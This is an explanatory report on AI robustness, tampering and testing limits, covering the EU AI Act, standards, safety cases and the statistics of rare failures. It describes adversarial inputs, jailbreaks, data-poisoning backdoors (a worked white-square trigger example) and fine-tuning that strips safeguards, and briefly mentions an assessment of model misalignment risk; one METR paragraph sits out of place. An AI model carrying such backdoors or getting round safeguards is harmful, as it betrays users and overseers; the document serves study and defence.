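# Robustness of AI systems to perturbed inputs and tampered models, and why exhaustive testing is impossible

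## What perturbed inputs and tampered models are

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri et al., 2026) defines robustness in machine learning as, roughly, a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. An input perturbation is any change to an input, accidental or deliberate, that should not affect whether the system behaves acceptably, such as grain in a photograph or a typing error in a question. Model tampering is an unauthorised or harmful change to the model itself, made through its training data, its weights, its internal activations or the files that store it. European law already requires high-risk AI systems to be robust. Testing is the obvious way to show robustness, but even small systems accept far too many inputs to test them all.

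### A model as a function

A trained model is a function that maps an input to an output. The mapping depends on the model's weights, a long list of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the model fits a set of examples. For input $x$ and weights $\theta$, the output is $f_\theta(x)$.

One example of an AI system is a digit classifier that takes a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 brightness values, and outputs one of the ten digits. MNIST, the standard collection of such pictures, has 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a four-layer network with 1.1 million weights for this task in *PRBench*, a comparison of training methods for robustness.

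Another example is a text assistant that accepts prompts of up to 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and writes a reply. Such systems usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The assistant can still be treated as a function if the random seed counts as part of the input.

A robustness claim about either system has the same form:

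$$\text{for every } x' \in B(x):\quad f_\theta(x') \in S(x)$$

$B(x)$ is the perturbation set, the set of changed versions of $x$ that the claim covers. $S(x)$ is the specification, here the set of acceptable outputs. The words "for every" make this a claim of worst-case robustness and make it hard to establish.

For the digit classifier both sets are easy to write down. If $x$ shows a 7, then $S(x)$ contains only the answer 7. The usual choice of perturbation set is a ball,

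$$B(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le \gamma\},$$

and with the most common way of measuring distance this means that no pixel changes by more than $\gamma$. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.3 for MNIST and to 8/255, about 0.03, for colour photographs. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) uses the same kind of ball for medical images.

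The ball only roughly approximates the set of inputs that look the same to a person. Shifting a handwritten 7 one pixel to the left wouldn't change how anyone reads it, but pixels along its edge may flip from black to white, which puts the new picture well outside the ball. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an essay on the state of research into attacks on AI models, therefore treats robustness within such a ball as necessary but not sufficient.

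Robustness is harder to define for the text assistant. Some claims about it still fit the pattern, such as the claim that a paraphrase of a factual question should get an equivalent answer. But the claims that worry developers most concern harmful output, and Rando and colleagues point out that a harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt. $B(x)$ therefore becomes the set of all prompts, and $S(x)$ becomes the set of replies that are not harmful, which nobody has formally defined.

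Anyone claiming that a system is robust also has to specify whether the claim covers the model alone or the whole product around it, and the conditions under which the system is meant to work, called its operating domain. Owotogbe and colleagues insist on this because evidence gathered under one set of conditions often does not hold under another. For example, a classifier that tolerates a stated level of random noise may still fail in fog.

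### Accidents and attacks

Many perturbations are unintentional. Sensors wear out, light changes, and people misspell words or phrase the same request differently. Sometimes the whole population of inputs changes, which researchers call distribution shift. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of a hospital that buys a new X-ray machine whose images differ in format from those in the training data. They also describe a feedback loop in which a film recommender changes its users' tastes and therefore its own future inputs.

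An adversarial input, by contrast, is one that someone has chosen to make the system fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)), lists stop signs that vision systems misclassified as speed limit signs and people whose glasses caused high-security systems to misidentify them. An adversarial input meant to get past a text assistant's safeguards is usually called a jailbreak.

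What an attacker can achieve depends on what they know, what they can change and what they want. A description of these is called a threat model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full system, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the specific defence in place to design the attack.

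A smudge on a lens and a careful forger might both produce the same $x'$ in $B(x)$. Dirt lands on the lens without regard to $f_\theta$, while the forger searches for inputs that $f_\theta$ gets wrong. Nolte and colleagues read the EU's AI Act as making roughly this distinction, with unintentional causes under "robustness" and intentional ones under "cybersecurity".

### Average accuracy, failure probability and the worst case

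People run three questions together when they ask how reliable a model is. Average accuracy is the share of ordinary, unperturbed inputs that the model gets right. Failure probability is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution produces unacceptable behaviour. For perturbations of one input $x$, with $Q$ for the distribution, it is

$$p(x) = \Pr_{x' \sim Q(\cdot \mid x)}\big[f_\theta(x') \notin S(x)\big].$$

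A model is worst-case robust at $x$ if $B(x)$ contains no failing input. Researchers also study worst-case robustness by asking how large the ball can grow before it contains a failure, or which point inside it produces the largest error (Zhao, 2025, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*).

The same network can score very differently on these three measures. Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 94.85% of the test photographs correctly. They then drew 100 random perturbations of each photograph, within a radius of about 0.03. For photographs it had originally classified correctly, the network still classified the perturbed versions correctly with an average probability of 97.64%. Under the strongest attack they ran, its accuracy was 0.0%. Failing inputs can fill such a small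 share of the ball that random noise seldom lands on one, yet still be easy to find for an attacker who can calculate which direction to move in.

The middle figure is an average. For about a tenth of the photographs, the network had less than a 99% chance of keeping its correct answer, so most of the failures came from that minority. The figure also depends on $Q$. At the larger radius of 0.12, the same network kept its correct answers with a probability of 47% when the noise was uniform and about 30% when it was Gaussian. A failure probability therefore means very little unless the distribution is stated. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) adds that the noise distribution may vary with the input, so one $Q$ does not fit every $x$.

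Researchers disagree about which of the questions deserves the effort. Zhao argues that the worst case matters for security, but that in benign surroundings it is enough to keep the risk of failure below an acceptable threshold. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) seeks a middle way by training models to be robust to most perturbations rather than all, much as control engineers have long done. Both positions are reasonable for a camera in bad weather. They are less reassuring when someone is trying to cause a failure, because an attacker does not draw inputs from $Q$. Even if a failure has a probability of one in a billion, an attacker who finds an input that triggers it can send that input on purpose and make the failure certain.

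### Where tampering can enter

So far the weights $\theta$ have stayed fixed. Tampering changes the weights or the computation that uses them, and it can begin before the model exists.

In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples. The attacker may want to make the model perform worse or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an attacker could add a few hundred pictures to the digit classifier's training set, each with a white square in one corner and the label 7. The trained classifier may read normal digits correctly but answer 7 whenever the square is present. NIST notes that this kind of backdoor attack requires control over both the training data and, later, the input that carries the trigger.

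Few developers build everything themselves, so changes can also come in through components supplied by others. An organisation may start from a model that another has trained and inherit any changes made to it. NIST's examples include malicious code from suppliers of model technology, and alterations to third-party libraries or even to the random number generator that the training program uses.

After training, a model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone with write access can edit or replace it. When the system runs, it loads a copy of the weights into memory, where a natural or induced electrical fault can flip a bit without changing the file on disk. An attacker with enough access can also alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, without changing the weights.

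The last way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. As with input perturbations, the same damage can come from an accident or an attack.

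Terminology in this area has not settled. Hossain and colleagues use "tampering" for changes to a model's weights or internal representations. NIST uses "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage. Its revised taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), is a draft open for comment until 18 December 2026.

### What it means to behave as expected after tampering

The demand that a model behave as expected "even when tampered with" can refer to any of three expectations, and evidence that a model meets one can be worthless for showing that it meets another.

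It can mean integrity, which is that nobody can change the model without the operator finding out. Integrity depends on the storage, the supply chain and the machines, and a person could check it without knowing anything about what the model does. It can also mean that the model contains no backdoor, which concerns how $f_\theta$ behaves, exactly as it stands, on inputs that carry a trigger the tester has never seen. A file can match the developer's original bit for bit and still contain a backdoor if the model was poisoned during training.

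Or it can mean tamper resistance, the degree to which a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights. Here the claim has to cover altered models as well as altered inputs:

$$\text{for every } \theta' \in T(\theta) \text{ and every } x' \in B(x):\quad f_{\theta'}(x') \in S(x)$$

where $T(\theta)$ is the set of modified weights that an attacker could reach. Rando and colleagues stress how much stronger this attacker is than one who can only edit inputs, and they put the number of weights at often a thousand times the number of input values. The digit classifier bears them out, with 1.1 million weights against 784 pixels.

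Tamper resistance does not make sense for every system. No design can stop someone who is free to retrain the digit classifier from making it wrong. Tamper resistance is more promising for the text assistant, because the attacker wants to remove the model's refusals while keeping it capable. Hossain and colleagues therefore count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general abilities, which in their experiments meant a drop of at most 10% on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that second condition, they would have counted some badly damaged models as dangerous.

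Whether a company can rely on integrity or needs tamper resistance depends largely on who holds the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can rely on integrity to a great extent. If it publishes the weights for download, any user can change a private copy, and only tamper resistance would still protect anyone. Hossain and colleagues observe that developers often evaluate safety only on the original model. These tests don't measure how the model would behave after a few hours of fine-tuning.

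### Oracles, failures and passes

A test gives a system an input and checks whether the output is correct. Whatever is used to decide this is called the test oracle. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, states, "A test is only as good as its oracle." Often a tester cannot readily determine the correct output in advance, which software engineers call the oracle problem.

The digit classifier mostly avoids this problem because the original picture already has a label, which also applies to every $x'$ in the ball if the ball is small enough for the digit to stay the same. Where there is no label, a tester can require only that $f_\theta(x') = f_\theta(x)$. This is metamorphic testing, which *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) recommends because it takes little effort, since nobody has to judge whether either answer is correct. But a classifier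 that reads a 7 as a 1 will pass if it makes the same mistake under every perturbation. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by measuring failure probability only on pictures that the model classified correctly before they were perturbed.

The problem is acute for the text assistant. Different replies to one prompt may be equally good, and what is acceptable can depend on who is asking, so correctness is, in the words of *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), "distributional rather than point-valued". Reading every reply is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that this judge is less reliable than a person, that an attacker may be able to fool it, and that a defence that resembles the judge will score well on the cases that both miss. Such faults can stay hidden for a long time, because every test run relies on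 the oracle without checking it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) proposes checking the oracle by planting faults in it and seeing whether they are detected.

Even with a perfect oracle, a single unacceptable output refutes a worst-case claim, because the claim covers every member of $B(x)$, while a pass rules out only one possible counterexample. If one perturbed picture in a million fails, 100 random tests will find no failure 99.99% of the time. To establish the claim, someone must either test every member of the set or produce a certificate, which is a proof that no member changes the result. One failure does not refute a claim about failure probability, such as the claim that fewer than one input in a thousand fails. A long run of passes is real evidence for such a claim, as long as the tester drew the inputs from the distribution that the claim names.

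## What laws, standards and safety cases require

Passing many tests shows only how one copy of a model behaved on one set of inputs. Users will send it other inputs and may be running a different copy. Lawmakers, standards bodies and developers have all tried to settle what evidence should cover these untested cases.

### Why the requirement might be central

A test result holds in use only if the deployed model is the one the tester examined and it behaves the same way on inputs the tester never tried, and the test doesn't establish either condition. Suppose a bank checks a credit-scoring model and finds that it treats men and women alike. That finding is weak evidence about next year's decisions if a supplier has since replaced the weights, or if the model treats the two groups differently when an applicant leaves a box blank. A measured error rate has the same limits, as does a text assistant's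 record of refusing dangerous requests. On this argument, robustness matters more than the other properties people want from an AI system, because the evidence for all of them depends on it.

A robust system can still be a bad one. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, separates verification from validation. Verification gives reasons or guarantees that a system meets its specification, while validation concerns whether the specification was the right one. A credit model that applies an unjust rule with perfect consistency passes verification but fails validation.

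The usual reply is that nobody can supply such guarantees and no regulator demands them, so developers should reduce risk in proportion to the potential harm. Nolte and colleagues argue that complex models can't be made completely resistant, because nobody can anticipate every type of attack, and attackers adapt to defences, so none is certain to hold even against a known type. In June, NIST (2026) drew a similar conclusion from a mathematical proof in the tradition of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

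The reply is right about guarantees. The argument for centrality shows that applying a test result to untested inputs requires some justification, but the justification need not cover every input. If the tester draws test inputs at random from those the system will meet, the average accuracy measured in the test applies to untested inputs within a known margin of error. This no longer holds when the inputs shift or an attacker chooses them. But proportionate risk reduction needs a justification too, because a company that calls its remaining risk acceptable has to estimate that risk for inputs nobody has tried.

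### Article 15 of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes the requirement law for high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as university admissions, hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. As Owotogbe and colleagues note, a provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

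*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to cope with them. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to deal with feedback loops. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and lists the kinds of attack that technical measures must address where appropriate.

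Nolte and colleagues matched this vocabulary to the terms that machine-learning researchers use. The examples below apply their reading to the digit classifier.

| Wording in Article 15 | Nearest idea in machine learning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, faults or inconsistencies | Robustness to noise and distribution shift | A new scanner produces fainter pictures |
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training examples | White squares in pictures with the label 7 |
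| Model poisoning | Manipulation of a trained model | A downloaded starting model with a backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs altered to cause a mistake | A 7 with a few pixels changed so that it reads as a 1 |
| Confidentiality attacks | Extraction of information about the model or its training data | Recovery of someone's handwriting |
| Model flaws | No established counterpart | Unclear |

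Nolte and colleagues propose reading "model flaws" as any flaws that let an attacker exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. The term could also mean ordinary programming bugs, but it comes at the end of a list of attacks that work on models without bugs. They suggest treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when the model was replaced with a program of hand-written rules. The white-square backdoor is specific to AI because it would disappear. A stolen server password is not, because the thief could tamper with the hand-written program just as easily.

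The Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", which looks stricter. Nolte and colleagues treat the first phrase as the general principle and the second as its meaning for robustness. Other articles limit what "as possible" demands by requiring providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, to balance the Act's requirements against one another, and to keep the remaining risk acceptable, but not to eliminate it. Because the state of the art changes, a level that is appropriate this year may not be appropriate later.

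The wording on attacks is weaker. Systems must be "resilient" rather than "as resilient as possible", and the technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the wording differs because providers have more control over their own errors than over other people's attacks. The weaker wording may be fair to providers, but it also makes the law more lenient where passing a test is the weakest evidence of robustness, since attackers look for inputs that the tests missed.

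Whether a system counts as robust depends heavily on how robustness is measured, which the Act mostly leaves open. Researchers often measure it as the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary test data and its accuracy on perturbed data, so the result changes with the perturbations and the accuracy metric. The photograph classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained in the ordinary way would look robust under random noise but extremely fragile under their strongest attack. Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the metric that makes its system look good. They also point out that the Act does not define "consistent" performance. It could mean low variance over time, but nobody has set a threshold.

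The AI Act is also hard to apply because it regulates whole systems, while most research concerns models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component and then combine the results. A certificate under the EU's older Cybersecurity Act can count as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as it covers them.

"Behaving as expected after tampering" can mean integrity, freedom from backdoors or tamper resistance. Article 15 fits the first two better than the third, because someone who downloads an openly published model and fine-tunes a private copy may have the developer's permission, and is then hard to call an unauthorised third party.

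### Article 55 and general-purpose models

The text assistant probably runs on what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many tasks besides those its developer trained it for. Article 55 applies only to those models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

Developers of these models must provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" and conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses. The accompanying recital, which explains the law but is not binding, mentions leaks, model theft, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures, which covers jailbreaks.

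Article 55 requires the developer of a very large model to defend it against attackers, but Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty to make it withstand accidents such as noisy data or a shift in its inputs. They think the omission may come from the politics of the negotiations, because the first draft of the Act did not cover general-purpose models. The gap narrows when someone builds such a model into a high-risk system, because Article 15 then applies to the system as well.

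Article 55 of the EU AI Act uses "adequate" where Article 15 uses "appropriate", and in English "adequate" might be a lower bar. The French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word for both, which suggests that the difference is an accident of drafting.

### Later dates and missing standards

Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in sensitive areas of use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The annotated *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

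Two other parts of the amendment affect robustness requirements. A provider that has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection, so that Article 15 and neighbouring articles can apply only in part there. The duties on general-purpose models, by contrast, have applied since 2 August 2025.

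The lawmakers gave late standards as one reason for the delay. The Act sets out broad requirements, and technical standards are supposed to turn these into something engineers can check. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, the standard becomes "harmonised", and a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The standards will therefore strongly influence what "appropriate" means in practice.

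European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes delays in the standards work. The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional fast track that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in public consultation. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version of the standard.

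One harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management, now exists. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reported that the Commission announced it on 19 October 2026. The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider could follow it fully and still not know how much noise its classifier should tolerate.

The draft standard closest to paragraph 5 is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity. According to the German standards body DIN (2026), it is meant to cover the attacks listed in Article 15 and provide objective criteria for deciding whether a given solution is good enough. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *prEN 18282*, shows that the draft went out for consultation in May 2026 and lists a publication date of 12 January 2027.

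Robustness to accidents has a less certain place in the programme. In 2025, draft prEN 18229-2 covered accuracy and robustness, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025). By July 2026, the draft with that number was titled "Transparency" in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authority. None of the major European drafts on that sheet has robustness in its title.

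By October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but following the code brings no presumption of compliance. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

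### International standards and the NIST taxonomy

Engineers who want guidance sooner can use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists an overview from 2021 and a second part from 2023. The overview groups methods into statistical, formal and empirical. The second part explains how to use formal methods, which prove that a property holds over a whole set of inputs. CEN and CENELEC have adopted the overview, but it is a technical report that describes methods without setting a pass mark, so someone still has to choose the perturbation set and decide what failure rate is tolerable.

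The most widely used vocabulary for attacks comes from NIST. Apostol Vassilev, Alina Oprea, Alie Fordyce, Xander Davies and Maia Hamin wrote the new draft edition of its taxonomy, released on 9 November 2026. It sorts attacks by learning method, by the stage of the system's life when they occur, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Developers can use these categories to write a threat model, and outsiders can use them to see which attackers it omits.

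The new edition concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as running programs or sending messages to carry out tasks. NIST's announcement (2026) highlights a separate index of attacks on them. Agents have a much larger perturbation set, because every web page or file an agent reads becomes part of its input, and strangers may have written it. The taxonomy creates no legal duties. NIST intends it as a common language for other standards and practice guides, so testers can use it to decide what to consider, but it doesn't specify how much testing is enough.

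### What an auditor should ask for

Someone has to judge whether test observations support the claim being made. Owotogbe and colleagues tried to work out what any method for making that judgement should include. They searched the research literature, kept 74 of 2,890 records, and drew from them 43 "meta-requirements", general demands that leave the choice of method open. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. The practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings, and all 43 requirements kept enough support to stay on the list. Their comments led to a 44th, on external components and supply chains.

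Strikingly, this last one had to come from practitioners, even though tampering often enters through suppliers. The ratings are fairly weak evidence. They show that people in the field find the list sensible, but Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured how well it works in real audits.

The framework starts from a specific claim, which must include the system, the conditions and the result that would count as a pass. For example, "Version 3 of the classifier reads at least 95% of the test pictures correctly under Gaussian noise of a stated strength" is specific enough, while "The digit classifier is robust" is too vague. The auditor then decides whether the evidence is adequate for that claim and records its limits. Changes in the model, the incoming data or the conditions of use can make old evidence unrepresentative, so the audit also needs rules for when to reassess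 the evidence. An auditor who uses earlier results to choose each new test needs statistical methods that account for that selection.

What an auditor can conclude also depends on their access. Owotogbe and colleagues add a third level to the familiar black-box and white-box access. This "outside-the-box" access can include code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. It matters a lot for tampering, because an auditor who can only send queries to the digit classifier is unlikely to find the white-square backdoor, while one who can look through the training pictures might notice several hundred white squares.

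### Safety cases

A safety case is a document that sets out a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways wrote safety cases long before AI developers did.

Suppose a parcel depot wants to use the digit classifier to read handwritten postcodes. The operator claims that the classifier will misread fewer than one digit in a thousand there. The operator supports this by arguing that the depot runs the same model the operator tested, that this model meets the target on the digits the depot receives, and that those digits will not change much before the next test.

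Each step needs its own evidence. The operator compares a digital fingerprint of the weights file with the one recorded at the test to show that the model is the same. To check the error rate, staff pick 5,000 digits at random from last month's parcels and find that the classifier read all of them correctly. A classifier that misread one digit in a thousand would read all 5,000 correctly only about 0.7% of the time. The operator repeats the sampling every month to catch changes.

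A good safety case also states what remains uncertain. The staff who checked the digits may have made mistakes. Handwriting in December may differ from November's, and a monthly sample would reveal this only after some parcels had been misrouted. The matching fingerprint doesn't rule out poisoned training data. If the model contains the white-square backdoor, a random sample of ordinary parcels will almost certainly miss it, and anyone who knows the trigger can use a sticker to misroute parcels. The operator might accept these risks because a misread digit usually delays a parcel by only a day, but the same evidence would not be nearly enough if the classifier read drug doses in a hospital.

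Some evidence in a safety case holds even if the model behaves badly on untested inputs. If the depot can stop the classifier at once and go back to sorting by hand, a failure does limited damage, although someone still has to notice the failure and order the stop.

An operator that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion, so it helps if an outsider examines the reasoning. Suppose an outsider agrees that the depot's error rate is low, but finds that most of last month's parcels came from one firm whose clerks write very neatly. The claim may still be true today, but it is much less durable than it looked, because it would lose its main support if that firm took its business elsewhere.

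METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but for a different reason. It attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The conclusion is therefore much less likely to hold for more capable models. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one, which weakens the evidence that the risk was low.

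To find either problem, the outsider would need the parcel records and an account of how the staff did their checks. A short written safety case might well leave these out.

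## Why the inputs cannot all be tested

The staff at the parcel depot checked 5,000 digits, but the classifier accepts vastly more pictures, and their number is easy to calculate.

### Counting the inputs

Each of the 784 pixels in a digit picture has one of 256 grey levels, so there are $256^{784}$ possible pictures, or about $10^{1888}$. Almost all of them look like static, and it doesn't matter how the classifier labels those, so it is fairer to count only the pictures close to a real one. If each pixel can move by up to 8 grey levels in either direction, it has 17 possible values, and the perturbation set around a single picture has $17^{784}$ members, which is more than $10^{964}$. This is an overestimate for a picture with black pixels, because a fully black pixel can only get lighter and so has nine possible values. But even an entirely black picture would have $9^{784}$ variants,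 or about $10^{748}$.

A billion computers that each tested a billion pictures per second would need more than $10^{938}$ years to test $10^{964}$ pictures. The universe is about $1.4 \times 10^{10}$ years old. Making the computers a million times faster would reduce the exponent in the number of years by only six. At the original speed, they could test every combination of values for 20 pixels within a year if the other 764 stayed fixed, but 21 pixels would take more than two years.

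The text assistant is even harder to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, but even if only two tokens made sense at each point in a prompt, there would still be $2^{1000}$ sensible prompts, or about $10^{301}$. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) considers the context windows of real models, the most text they can take in at once. Some hold a full library shelf of text, and he concludes that there aren't enough resources on Earth to try every string that fits.

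The assistant also rereads the conversation each time it replies, so an early message can change its response to a later one. Ten user messages of 1,000 tokens each can form $10^{50{,}000}$ different sequences. If the assistant opens a web page of 10,000 tokens, that multiplies the count by another $10^{50{,}000}$. Testing every input once still wouldn't be enough, because replies are partly random. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that refuses a prompt on most attempts can sometimes give useful instructions for making a dangerous substance if someone keeps resending the prompt.

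Testing a claim of tamper resistance also requires testing altered models. If the digit classifier stores each of its 1.1 million weights in 32 bits, it has about 35 million bits. A tester could flip each bit in turn and try the 35 million altered models on a few pictures. But there are about $6 \times 10^{14}$ ways to flip two bits, and about $10^{10{,}600{,}000}$ possible settings of all the weights.

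The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this kind of argument long before modern AI, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970). He calculated that testing a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers on all $2^{54}$ possible inputs would take more than 10,000 years. The billion computers above would finish in a fiftieth of a second, but faster computers will not make it possible to test all $10^{964}$ of the classifier's pictures.

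Dijkstra's explanation of why untested inputs matter holds up better today. The multiplication circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Testing a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and that anyone who wants more assurance must look inside the mechanism.

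### The 3/p rule

Random tests can support a weaker claim, which is that failures are rare. Suppose a tester draws inputs independently from a distribution $Q$, and each one fails with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ tests in a row all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, the tester needs enough tests that a system failing with probability $p$ would pass them all only 5% of the time:

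$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$. Conversely, $n$ tests without a failure support a claim that the error rate is below about $3/n$. The depot's 5,000 correct readings therefore support an error rate below 6 in 10,000. If one test had failed, supporting an error rate below $p$ would have taken about $4.7/p$ tests.

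For a failure probability of one in a million, the rule requires about 3 million tests without a failure. That is feasible for the digit classifier if someone has enough labelled pictures, but very expensive for the text assistant if people have to read the replies. Even at that rate, a service that answers a billion queries a day produces 1,000 failures every day. Jones and colleagues note that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions daily. A thousand tests without a failure are compatible with 3 million failures per billion queries.

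Showing that a system will fail less than once, on average, in $N$ uses takes about $3N$ tests, so testers would have to use the system about three times as much as its users will. Some methods need fewer tests, but they require further assumptions about how failures are distributed.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Civil airliners are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per $10^9$ hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that this requirement is not excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has roughly a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. If failures arrive at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so it takes about $3/\lambda$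 failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than $\lambda$. For a rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, that is 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of testing a single copy.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Waiting for its first failure would take over a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Testing faster than real time can shorten the wait if the system receives inputs slowly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 1.3 years. But a flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second, so testing at that speed would be no faster than real time, and someone also has to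 check whether each answer was right.

Developers usually fix the faults that testing finds, but these fixes help less and less as testing goes on. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which is a particular worry with neural networks because retraining a network to correct one mistake can change its behaviour on many other inputs.

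Another idea is to run several separately written programs and take a majority vote. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and do so independently, at least two fail together on only about three in a trillion. Butler and Finelli object that someone has to establish the independence, and joint failures that rare take just as long to observe. The programs also may not be independent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for every version. The same doubt about independence applies when a second model filters a text assistant's replies.

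Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian reasoning to examine whether prior knowledge about a system can shorten the test. An observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate who sees $t_0$ hours without a failure should give the system a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of surviving another $t$ hours. Even odds of surviving another billion hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who wants even odds for a million hours after testing for only a thousand must have believed almost as much before the test began, and any justification for that belief must come from other evidence.

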